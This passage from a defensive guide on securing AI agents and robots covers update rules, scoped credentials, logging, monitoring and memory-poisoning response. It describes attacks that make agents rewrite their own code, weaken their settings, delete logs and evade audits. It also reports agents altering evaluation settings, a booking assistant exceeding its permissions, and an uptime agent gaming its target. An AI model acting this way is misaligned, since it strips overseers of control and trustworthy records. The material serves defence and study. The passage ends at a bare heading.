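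Owners could do little while they waited. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but added that they would need to hack the robot to secure it properly. Makris warned that an attacker could stop an infected robot from installing new firmware. A robot in that state needs a recovery method that the attacker can't change, such as a permanent bootloader.

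In February 2026, researchers found a flaw in how Unitree protected its updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, explains that an attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and get a robot to trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree then sold, though nobody had published a way to get such an update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. A digital signature would avoid this problem, because the robot would hold only the public key.

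In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more routes to full control of the G1 EDU, one of which also started with Bluetooth. Unitree handled these better. Its cloud service had been giving out robots' keys without checking who owned them, and Unitree added that check within about two months of the report, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). It also paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty. The cloud fix interrupted the demonstrated attack without owners having to do anything, but the flaws in the robots remained.

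On August 28, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware that fixed the flaws described in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the update should block the attack, but Laflamme had not checked. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw, this one in Unitree's Go2.

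As with OpenClaw, the number of known flaws partly reflects how many people have looked for them, since Unitree's robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy and take apart. Modern Robotics also describes a new public database in which about half of the robot flaws (127 of 255) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some of the other 128 may have fixes that nobody has documented.

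### UN Regulation 156

Carmakers work under stricter rules. UN Regulation 156, which came into force on January 22, 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021), covers software updates in countries that use type approval, where an authority approves a vehicle's design before the maker can sell it. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation aims to keep a vehicle's software within that approval throughout the vehicle's life.

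A vehicle maker needs an audited system for managing updates. For each update, it must identify the vehicles concerned and assess whether the change affects their approval. An identification number, the RXSWIN, shows which approved software a system such as the brakes should have. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), a vehicle updated over the air must have enough power, install the update safely, recover if it fails and inform the user. itemis' *UNECE R156* adds that the vehicle must be in a safe state during the update.

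The rules suit conventional software better than driving models. An engineer can usually show that a repair to the radio does not affect the brakes, but after retraining a driving model, the maker has to test the car's behaviour widely. The definitions reproduced in Glama's *UN R156* count a change of configuration parameters as a software update, which could cover changes to an on-board agent's instructions. However, they describe an update as a "package", so they may not cover changes to a remote model, for which the provider sends no package to the car.

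In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles instead of obtaining type approval, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if it finds a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla issued an over-the-air update with more prominent alerts and additional checks, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

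In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether that remedy was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla could confirm within weeks that its cars had received the software, but it was much harder to show whether drivers paid more attention.

### When a security fix can't wait

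A maker that discovers an urgent flaw in its robots has to decide how much physical testing to do before releasing the repair. The case for testing longer is that a small software change can delay a braking command or disrupt a sensor, and a fleet-wide release puts any such fault into every machine. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* warns that updates can cause safety problems or add vulnerabilities. If attackers must be near a robot to exploit the flaw, they will also reach fewer machines than a faulty update would.

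A hijacked robot is also a physical danger. Laflamme points out that an attacker could turn off the collision detection of a G1 robot, which weighs about 90 pounds. Infection can spread between robots. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw in machines that haven't installed it.

US regulators accepted a version of this argument in July 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had put foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, on its list of national-security risks, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Under existing rules, the listing would have blocked updates even to robots the FCC had already authorised. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows protective updates until at least January 1, 2029. Makers must still submit test results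 before making some changes.

A short delay also buys less safety than it seems to. Suppose an update causes one dangerous movement per 10,000 hours of operation. Twenty test robots running for 24 hours have only a 4.7% chance of revealing it:

1 − exp(−480/10,000) ≈ 0.047

If an update causes one faulty movement in every 10,000 hours of operation, a small test fleet might have to run for about two months to have a 95% chance of showing the fault. After release, 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would produce about ten such movements on the first day. A day of testing can catch a robot that fails to brake at all, but rare faults call for simulation, tests aimed at the changed code, and a gradual release.

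Makers should therefore decide how quickly to release a fix according to which layer of the system it changes. They can repair a cloud service immediately, as Unitree did, if the repair doesn't change how robots move. They can release a fix to the Bluetooth program after a few hours of checks on braking and restarting, beginning with a small share of the fleet. Changes to motor firmware or to the model that chooses movements should go through the full physical tests, even when the flaw is urgent. During those tests, the owner can disable the vulnerable connection or, if that isn't possible, park the robots. A warehouse can usually manage without some of its robots for a week, but parking is a much harder choice for a hospital or for someone whose only car has the flaw.

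## Who may change the agent, and what it may reach

A warehouse robot's speed limit holds no matter what the model commands, because the model can't rewrite the motor firmware that enforces it. The office assistant needs the same separation. It has to open mail and files to do its job, but that access should not let it change its own software, settings or permissions. Many agents lack this separation, often because the account that runs the model's commands also owns the harness's files.

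### Permission to work and permission to maintain

The table gives a sensible division for an office assistant that runs entirely on the company's own servers. "The assistant" here means the model and the tools it can use. The harness can do some things the model cannot control, such as writing the log.

| Part | Who may write to it | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model team, from a signed release | Use them |
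| Harness | The update service, after an administrator approves a release | Propose a fix |
| Instructions | Administrators, with a second person's approval | Suggest new wording |
| Skills and tool servers | Administrators, from the internal store | Request one |
| Memory | The assistant, and users who correct it | Add notes labelled with their source |
| Logs | The harness and the services it uses, which can only add entries | Nothing |
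| Firmware | Administrators, using the hardware maker's updates | Nothing |
| The assistant's permissions | Identity administrators | Ask for a temporary grant |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. An agent that can grant itself permissions effectively has all the permissions it can grant, even those missing from its official list. If a malicious email gets the agent to widen its own access, the limit that should have contained the attack is gone. The wider access may also remain after someone deletes the email.

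A person or a fixed policy outside the model should decide what access the assistant gets. The assistant can request access, since it often knows best what a task lacks. The company also has to block indirect ways of gaining access. An agent might edit the file that stores its permissions, or start a second agent with broader ones. The six agencies therefore want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. A second agent should receive no more access than the first one has, and for no longer. The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

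### One task, from sign-in to expiry

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and draft a reply. OpenAI's August 2026 guide recommends creating a separate token for each task and exchanging it for narrower credentials. For this task, the steps could be:

1. The employee signs in through the company's single sign-on, which identifies the person.
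2. An identity service identifies the running harness. It checks evidence such as the machine and the hash of the software, then issues a certificate that expires within hours.
3. The company's authorisation server creates a task token. It names the employee, the harness and the purpose, and permits reading one email thread and one purchase order and saving one draft.
4. The harness exchanges the task token for a 15-minute credential that works only at the mail service, and another that works only at the file store.
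5. At each request, the service checks who is acting, for whom, and whether the task permits the action.
6. When the draft is ready, the authorisation server ends the grant. The company checks for lasting effects, such as a new sharing link.

If hidden text in the invoice tells the assistant to forward the thread to a stranger, the model may try, but the mail service will reject the request because the task permits only a draft. OpenAI warns that a credential for the harness does not authorise any particular task, and that connecting a tool does not give permission to use everything it offers.

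*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes how to authenticate and authorize agents using existing standards, mainly OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The draft says the model must never have access to credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them. The harness adds the credential after the model has chosen an action. The draft also rejects static API keys for identifying agents, because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and do not show who is using them.

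An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. The draft's remedy is to make the agent prove that it also holds a private key. With ‖ for "followed by" and H for a hash function, the agent sends

proof = Sign(private key, destination ‖ expiry time ‖ unique number ‖ H(identity token))

The service verifies the proof with the public key in the identity token, and can reject a number it has seen before. A thief who finds the identity token in a log file can't use it without the private key. Inside a large service, one program often passes a request to another, and the identity token could leak along the way. The service can replace it with a transaction token, which is valid only for that request and its details. A thief who stole a transaction token could not reuse it to make a larger payment.

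If the employee later wants the assistant to send the reply, the draft requires the authorisation server to issue a new grant, for example after the employee approves a notification on a phone. A click on "Allow" in the assistant's own window is not enough. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation midway through a task.

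The draft leaves a harder problem out of scope: how to turn a request like "deal with this invoice" into a list of permissions. If the model writes the list after reading the invoice, text in the invoice can influence the list. The company can set fixed limits for common tasks, or settle the list before the model reads anything from outside. A person will still need to decide on unusual requests.

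### Standards in progress

An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and, by September 2026, had replaced it with its own version. The description of the draft as an individual proposal in OpenAI's guide is therefore out of date. The new version is still a draft, so none of its requirements are binding. Its contributors work for companies such as OpenAI, AWS and Okta, which sell agents or identity services, but it relies mostly on standards already in wide use.

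NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, was still inviting comments to help settle the project's scope. (The page now writes "SI", for superintelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

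In August, NIST drew on the comments to describe weak practices in agent identity, many of which, it noted, have troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. Guidance on tokens in general is further along. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting them from misuse. A company can therefore begin protecting its tokens now, but NIST has no finished guide to agent identity.

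### What can happen in 15 minutes

A 90-day key lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token:

90 days × 24 hours × 4 quarter-hours = 8,640

The token therefore limits a thief's time to 1/8,640 of what the key allows, but the damage does not fall by the same factor. Suppose a thief needs three minutes to copy a folder of contracts, and steals the credential at a random moment in its life. The chance that enough time remains is

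1 − 3/15 = 80%

for the token and almost 100% for the key. Against this attack, the short lifetime prevents only one theft in five. It helps far more against slow attacks, such as reading someone's mail for weeks, and against a thief who finds an old credential in a forgotten file.

At ten requests a second, a program can make 9,000 requests in 15 minutes. That is enough to copy or delete thousands of files, and a single request can make a payment or send a confidential document to an outsider. The attacker may also create something that outlasts the stolen token, such as a rule that forwards all new mail. If the attacker has taken over the agent instead, the agent can keep renewing its credentials for as long as the task runs.

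The company should therefore limit what a token can do as well as how long it lasts. A token that permits 20 file reads exposes at most 20 files, whether it lasts 15 minutes or an hour. An otherwise unlimited token that lasts five minutes would still allow 3,000 requests. For high-impact actions, the six agencies recommend issuing credentials only when they are needed. A payment credential could work only once, for one amount and one recipient.

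### The update agent and the firewall logs

An agent that installs updates can also become a confused deputy. In the six agencies' example, an agent installs patches on company devices and can write anywhere in their file systems. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, so the insider deletes possible evidence without stealing a password or hiding any text.

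The service that protects the logs should check more than the agent's permissions. It should allow an action only if it belongs to all three of these sets:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Deleting firewall logs is in the first set but not in the other two, so the request fails. The company should still remove it from the first set, since an agent doesn't need access to firewall logs to install patches. The agencies also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it.

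The same rule helps with less dramatic cases, such as the agencies' example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Checking the requester's permissions would keep the other meetings private. The check gives less protection against prompt injection, because the requester is still a genuine employee who may be allowed to send mail. The task's permissions then have to stop the attack, so they must be narrow. A nightly job with no requester needs a named owner whose permissions apply instead.

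A smart meter's updater avoids the problem because it can only install signed firmware for that kind of meter. A company can build a similar updater for its laptops. The agent chooses which laptops to update and when, but a conventional program checks the patch's signature and installs it, so the agent needs no write access to the laptops.

### The uptime agent

An agent can also misuse its authority when nobody is attacking it. The six agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. They call this specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

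Sometimes an availability target makes skipped updates almost inevitable. Suppose a server needs a ten-minute restart every month to install updates. That adds up to 120 minutes a year, so the server can be available at most 99.977% of the time. A target of 99.99% allows only about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so no agent can meet it and also install every update.

Telling the agent not to disable updates would help, but the agent would still weigh that instruction against its uptime target. It would be better to leave planned maintenance out of the uptime figure and to run the update schedule from an account the agent cannot use. The agent could then ask to postpone a restart during a busy hour, but it couldn't cancel the update.

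### Permission decisions that go out of date

Some harnesses check permissions once, at start-up, and reuse the result. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company's customer-support agent looks up account information and uses a scheduling component from an outside supplier. The company gives the component broad access without reviewing it properly. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the stored result, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. Weak separation between the company's agents also lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

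The agent's permissions may have been reasonable when someone approved them, but since then the component may have changed, the employee may have moved to another department, or the task may have ended. If a harness caches each permission decision for an hour, a permission that an administrator withdraws at a random moment will stay in effect for another 30 minutes on average.

Kasselman and colleagues say services can subscribe to notices about withdrawn access and must stop using stored decisions once a notice arrives. This works only if the notice gets through, so consequential actions still need their own check. In *AGENTWARD*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) present AgentWard, a design they built as a prototype for OpenClaw. It goes further by letting a later layer block an action that an earlier layer allowed, and by inspecting skills again whenever they change.

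Checking every action adds little delay, since a permission check usually takes milliseconds and a model often takes seconds to choose an action. The bigger drawback is that the assistant depends on the service that checks permissions. If that service fails, the assistant should stop sending mail and making payments, even though this will annoy employees.

### Agents that install skills or edit their own code

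OpenClaw and similar assistants can extend themselves by installing skills or rewriting their own code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers, so owners can't assume that an agent won't change the controls on it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent to a computer shared by untrusted users. The model corresponds to a user, the harness to the kernel that controls access, tools to the functions the kernel offers, and skills to programs. An operating system stops a user without the right permission from overwriting the kernel, whatever the user's reason for trying, so it doesn't have to rely on users' good judgement. In many agents, by contrast, the model's commands run with the same privileges as the code that is supposed to restrict them.

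The comparison with an operating system is most useful for files, settings and network connections, where ordinary software can enforce a rule. It is less useful for the text a model reads. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, but the four agents in the study put the results of different tools into one shared context, where one tool's output can influence the next action. Processors can also mark an area of memory as data that must never run as code, but nobody has found an equally dependable way to stop a model from treating data as instructions.

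Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three alternatives. IronClaw was designed for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. In 11 of the attacks, someone who could message the agent simply asked it to do something harmful. The other five used a skill. The researchers restored each virtual machine to the same state before every test and watched the operating system to see what the agent actually did. Six of the attacks concern changes to the agent or its records.

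| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace part of the agent's own code | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Change its settings to weaken security | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Download and run new code through a skill | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Overwrite its memory through a skill | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
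| Delete log entries | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Evade its security audit | Succeeded | Not applicable | Not applicable | Succeeded |

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. IronClaw's result is less impressive than it looks, because four of the attacks did not apply to it. Ten of the attacks were each blocked by at least one agent, so developers could make considerable progress by copying one another's protections. For example, NemoClaw's read-only settings protected its code and configuration, but not its memory or logs.

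The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three tries, so the table shows which attacks can succeed but not how often they do. They mostly used default settings, though they turned on Nanobot's recommended sandbox. They tested versions from spring 2026 and reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may since have fixed some of them.

The choice of model also mattered more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. The attempts to change its code and settings both failed, but the attempt to delete log entries still worked. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 made almost no difference, with six successful attacks instead of seven. To save money, the researchers did not adapt their prompts to GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw, so a more persistent attacker might have done better.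 Denying the model write access to a file gives more assurance than relying on the model to refuse to change it.

An agent can still help improve its own code. OpenAI describes a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose its fix but can't add it to the main code. The company could maintain the office assistant's harness in the same way. The assistant would propose a change, a person would review it, and the company would test, sign and install it like any other release. A short script that the assistant writes for one task in a sandbox doesn't need this process, as long as the harness deletes it afterwards.

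Skills need similar rules. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill, besides adding an ability, could change the list of folders where the agent looks for programs. The agent would then run an attacker's program instead of a trusted one. The assistant may ask for a skill, but an administrator should install it after vetting, and the folders that hold skills and tools should be read-only while the assistant works.

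This removes much of what people like about OpenClaw, which can acquire a new ability during a conversation. Someone experimenting with an agent on a spare computer may reasonably keep that freedom. For an assistant that opens a whole company's mail, the added security is worth waiting a day for a new skill.

### Narrow authority and useful work

A meter's authority is narrow and fixed, since only new signed firmware can widen it. Task tokens can make the office assistant's authority just as narrow for a few minutes, but not fixed, because the next task needs different access. Over a year, the assistant may use almost every permission the company is willing to grant.

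The authorisation server that issues these permissions is therefore a very attractive target. Whoever controls it can create a valid grant for any task, just as a thief with a meter maker's signing key can approve any firmware. Few people should be able to change the server's rules, and the assistant should have no access to those rules.

Tight limits also take up employees' time. Suppose an employee gives the assistant 20 tasks a day, each taking ten actions. If every action needed approval, the employee would get 200 requests. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes, and most people would soon approve them without reading. Pirch and colleagues expect this to happen with agents, as it already does with phone apps. If only payments and messages to outsiders needed approval, there might be five requests a day, few enough to read properly.

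Limits on reading are harder to set. An assistant that can open only one email thread with a supplier can't tell an employee what the company agreed with that supplier last year. But access to more mail gives an attacker more to steal. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read sensitive records, requiring approval before it sends a message doesn't undo that. As with EchoLeak, the danger comes from letting an assistant both read widely and send data out, so an assistant that needs to contact outsiders freely for a task should see only the files for that task.

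OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can lead people to use less controlled tools. An employee who can't get an answer from the company's assistant may paste a contract into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no control over it. The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks doesn't remove this danger, because employees will still have sensitive work to do.

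For most offices, a reasonable starting point is to let the assistant save drafts and read whatever the requesting employee can read, without asking. It should need approval for each payment and each message to an outsider, and have no permission to install software or change its own settings. The company can relax the approval rules for particular tasks, such as confirming meetings with known clients, once its records show that employees almost never reject those requests.

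## Monitoring, incident response and recovery

Approval rules and narrow permissions prevent many mistakes by the office assistant, but the company also has to notice the ones that get through. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Checking the assistant's files for tampering would probably have revealed nothing, since it was pursuing the task its user had set. A company therefore has to check both that the installed software is still what it approved and that the agent is acting within its task.

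### Software records and behaviour records

| Record | What it shows | Is the software still approved? | Is the agent within its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Whether the harness, weights, instructions and skills match the signed manifest | Yes | No |
| Firmware measurements | What the server loaded at start-up | Yes | No |
| Version changes | Who installed what, and when | Yes | Only helps to date a change in behaviour |
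| Identity | Which agent acted, and for whom | No | Yes |
| Tool calls | What the agent asked each tool to do | No | Yes |
| Approvals | What a person or a fixed policy allowed | No | Yes |
| Effects | What changed in the mailbox, file store or bank account | No | Yes |

A separate program can hash the assistant's files every night and compare the results with the company's manifest, while attestation covers the firmware. A mismatch can come from an attack, but also from an urgent repair that an administrator forgot to record.

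To judge an agent's behaviour, the company compares what the task allowed with what happened. It cannot establish what happened from the agent's tool calls alone, because a request can fail, or take effect even though the tool returned an error. The service that receives the request therefore has to keep its own record of what took effect.

### A record of one email

Suppose the assistant sends a reply about an invoice on Thursday, December 3. A complete record might look like this.

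| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-03, 14:02:15 UTC | Mail gateway |
| Task and action | Task 7716, action 6 | Authorisation server |
| Agent | Office assistant, harness 5.2.0, manifest hash 3fa9…c1 | Identity service |
| Acting for | M. Silva, accounts department | Authorisation server |
| Purpose | Answer supplier's question about invoice 2041 | Authorisation server |
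| Tool and action | Mail, send | Mail gateway |
| Recipients | billing@supplier.example, archive@example.net | Mail gateway |
| Attachment | Hash 41ab…07 | Mail gateway |
| Text the model had read | Email thread 558, purchase order 913, memory note 8841 | Harness |
| Permission | Allowed under grant 604 | Authorisation server |
| Approval | M. Silva, 14:01:50, for these recipients and this attachment | Authorisation server |
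| Result | Delivered as message 19a7 | Mail gateway |
| Hash of previous record | c07e…52 | Log service |
| Hash of this record | 88d1…3b | Log service |

Munoz bases a proposed record format on the list of minimum fields in the IETF draft on agent identity. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Without them, the record would show that the assistant sent an approved email, but not that a copy went to archive@example.net.

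The record contains no explanation from the model. A model's visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of why it acted, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has identified more than twenty ways current oversight methods could degrade.

### Who writes the log

If the assistant could edit this record, anyone who took control of it through a prompt injection could remove the second recipient. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend running agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs. Tests by Pirch and colleagues showed that many agents lack this protection.

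A hash chain makes changes to a log's earlier entries visible, much like the register in measured boot. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. However, someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that makes its latest hash available so the company can keep a copy in storage that nobody can overwrite.

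A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. When the researchers altered other records, a majority of the human reviewers noticed in only 37% of cases, even with careful reading.

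Keeping a second record outside the harness worked much better. Dai and colleagues separately recorded the traffic between harness and model, then compared this with the harness's own record. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also exposed an ordinary bug in the coding agent SWE-agent, which had left some of the model's tool calls out of its own records in 19 of 28 runs. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the harness wrote the record.

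The mail gateway can keep a second log of the office assistant's emails. In a teaching example, Zhao describes a signed agent log with three emails and a gateway log with four. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth. Giving the agent its own account would remove that doubt. The company could still alter all its own logs, which matters in a dispute with a customer or regulator. Emirdag proposes in another IETF draft that an independent party hold the records.

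Entries can also disappear by accident. If a database crashes and loses its newest entries, the shorter chain still verifies. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a permission service that saves each decision to disk before it answers the agent, and refuses to answer if the save fails. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of deliberately caused fault, every decision that reached a client was in the log. With a faster setting that confirmed decisions before saving them, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, and chain verification detected none of the losses.

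Saving each decision first slows the service down. On a laptop, it managed a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. That would be enough for an office of 1,000 employees who each give the assistant 20 tasks a day. At ten actions per task, they would generate 200,000 actions a day, or about seven a second over eight hours. The log lists decisions, not completed actions. The service recorded decisions for 287 of Shaw's requests that received no answer, so the gateway's record of the effect is still needed.

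### Storage and privacy

At two kilobytes per record, the same office would produce 400 megabytes of logs a day, or 100 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Keeping everything the model reads would take 80 gigabytes a day and 20 terabytes a year if it averaged 400 kilobytes per action. Much of that is repetition, because the harness usually resends the earlier part of a task to the model at each step. Storing the text once per task would reduce the yearly total to about 2 terabytes.

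At $20 per terabyte a month, storing even 20 terabytes of logs would cost only $400 a month, although services that index logs for searching can charge much more. Privacy is a harder problem than cost, because a full log collects salary letters, medical notes and any passwords pasted into requests. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action while minimising private content. The record above follows this advice by identifying the email thread without copying it.

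An investigator may still need the text itself. One compromise is to encrypt it separately, keep it only for a short time, and put only its hash in the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which the company can later erase the encrypted text without breaking the chain. If the text is short, such as an email address, someone could still guess it and check the guess against the hash. Adding a random value to the text before hashing, and erasing that value along with the text, prevents this.

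### A thousand alerts for ten attacks

A behavioural baseline is a description of an agent's normal activity, such as how many files it opens per task and whom it usually emails. A detector compares new actions with the baseline and raises an alert when they differ too much. Suppose that ten of the office's 1,000,000 actions in a working week are malicious, and that the detector catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

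real alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1% are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, roughly a full working week for two people. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 100 times lower for half the alerts to be real.

Test results can hide how often a detector would raise false alerts in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of its detector's alerts were correct, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. The paper notes that most alerts would be false at realistic failure rates. If only 1% of runs failed and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the successful runs, at most about 9% of its alerts would be correct, even if it caught every failure.

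Combining alerts can reduce the number of false alarms the company has to investigate. If it investigates only tasks with at least two alerts, and false alarms are independent, it would review about five harmless tasks a week instead of roughly 1,000 separate actions. But it would miss an attack that needs only one email. False alarms are also rarely independent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) attributes them mostly to legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups, the launch of a new service or emergency repairs. One unusual but legitimate task can therefore set off many alerts.

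A smart meter is much easier to monitor than the office assistant. It might send a reading every half hour to one server, so the utility can treat a connection to any other address as suspicious. A million meters would send 48 million readings a day without triggering a false alarm, as long as the utility updates the rule when the server's address changes. The assistant emails new people and opens unfamiliar files every day as part of its job, so a similar rule would often raise false alarms.

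The company can make the assistant easier to monitor, more like the meter, by checking each task against its own permissions. If a task token allows two files and the assistant requests a third, the file store rejects the request and records it. This check needs no statistical baseline. The request may be an innocent mistake, but it's a better reason to review the task than unusually high activity.

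Baselines also go out of date. A new model may open twice as many files as the old one, which would make every task look abnormal. The company then has to rebuild the baseline from recent activity. If an attacker is already active, the new baseline will include the attacker's activity, and the detector will treat it as normal.

### Monitoring in practice

Uber has published the most useful results from a working system. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than ten months of monitoring coding agents on a fleet that grew to over 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day. A cheap model screens each session, and a stronger one investigates anything suspicious by checking the tools' source code and the company's policies. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless (mostly from Uber's own security testers), and 49% were false.

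That is far better than 1%, partly because the most common problem, passwords and keys that people or agents had accidentally sent outside the company, occurred often. The figures don't show how many deliberate attacks the system missed. On the researchers' own benchmark, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. By the rule used earlier for clean trials, zero in 260 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The system caught only one of five attacks that abused excessive permissions.

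Uber's monitor collects data hourly, so a leaked password had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. The security team therefore added a simple check that scans prompts for passwords and keys before they leave the employee's computer. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were genuine. Dai and colleagues' results show another weakness in the hourly monitor. It reads files that the coding agents write, so a compromised agent could put false records in them.

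*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM researchers attacked two proprietary agent systems in 2025 and could run their own commands on the machines hosting both. One development team had relied on its cloud's existing monitoring, which did not flag the malicious activity because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The systems also did not always log the agent's internal steps, which investigators would need to work out why it had misbehaved.

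The evidence for AgentWard, the layered defence for OpenClaw, is much thinner. Zhang and colleagues evaluate it with two attack scenarios, a malicious skill and a web page designed to plant instructions in the agent's memory. They explain how its layers interrupt each attack but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Still, AgentWard sensibly inspects changes to memory files before the agent makes them, when a harmful note is easiest to stop.

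### How a document poisons memory

Memory poisoning is an attack that plants false information or instructions in an agent's memory, where they can affect later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes memory as a sequence of updates. If *M*ₜ is the memory after task *t*, *R*ₜ is the record of everything that happened during the task, and *U* is the procedure that decides what to save, then

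*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ)

A poisoned document read during task *t* is part of *R*ₜ, so it can change *M*ₜ. The next task draws on *M*ₜ and may save more notes based on it without any further action by the attacker.

Some published attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates from memory would prevent. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection protect memory only partly. It also found that agents that save and recall notes more readily do better on long tasks, but their memory is easier to poison.

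Suppose an employee asks the office assistant on Monday to summarise a supplier's contract. Hidden text in the contract says that the accounts department now archives invoice emails at archive@example.net. The assistant saves this as note 8841, and over the next three days it copies five invoice replies to that address. Employees approve the replies because they recognise the main recipient and overlook the added address. On Thursday afternoon, the mail gateway raises an alert because an unfamiliar outside address has received copies from several unrelated conversations. The company responds in seven steps.

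| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Stop the task | Suspends the assistant's virtual machine and blocks new tasks |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels tokens and sessions already issued, and refuses new ones |
| Isolate the tool | Disconnects the document reader and makes shared memory read-only |
| Preserve evidence | Copies the suspended machine, memory, contract, logs and version hashes to storage the assistant cannot reach |
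| Restore a known-good state | Reinstalls the approved versions and restores memory from before the attack |
| Replay tests | Runs the affected tasks again in a sandbox, with the contract included |
| Resume | Returns the assistant to a few employees first, with drafts only |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking credentials and cutting outside connections first, since these steps work even before anyone knows where the malicious text is. Suspending the machine is better than shutting it down, because a shutdown erases its working memory and any evidence there.

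### Stopping and revoking

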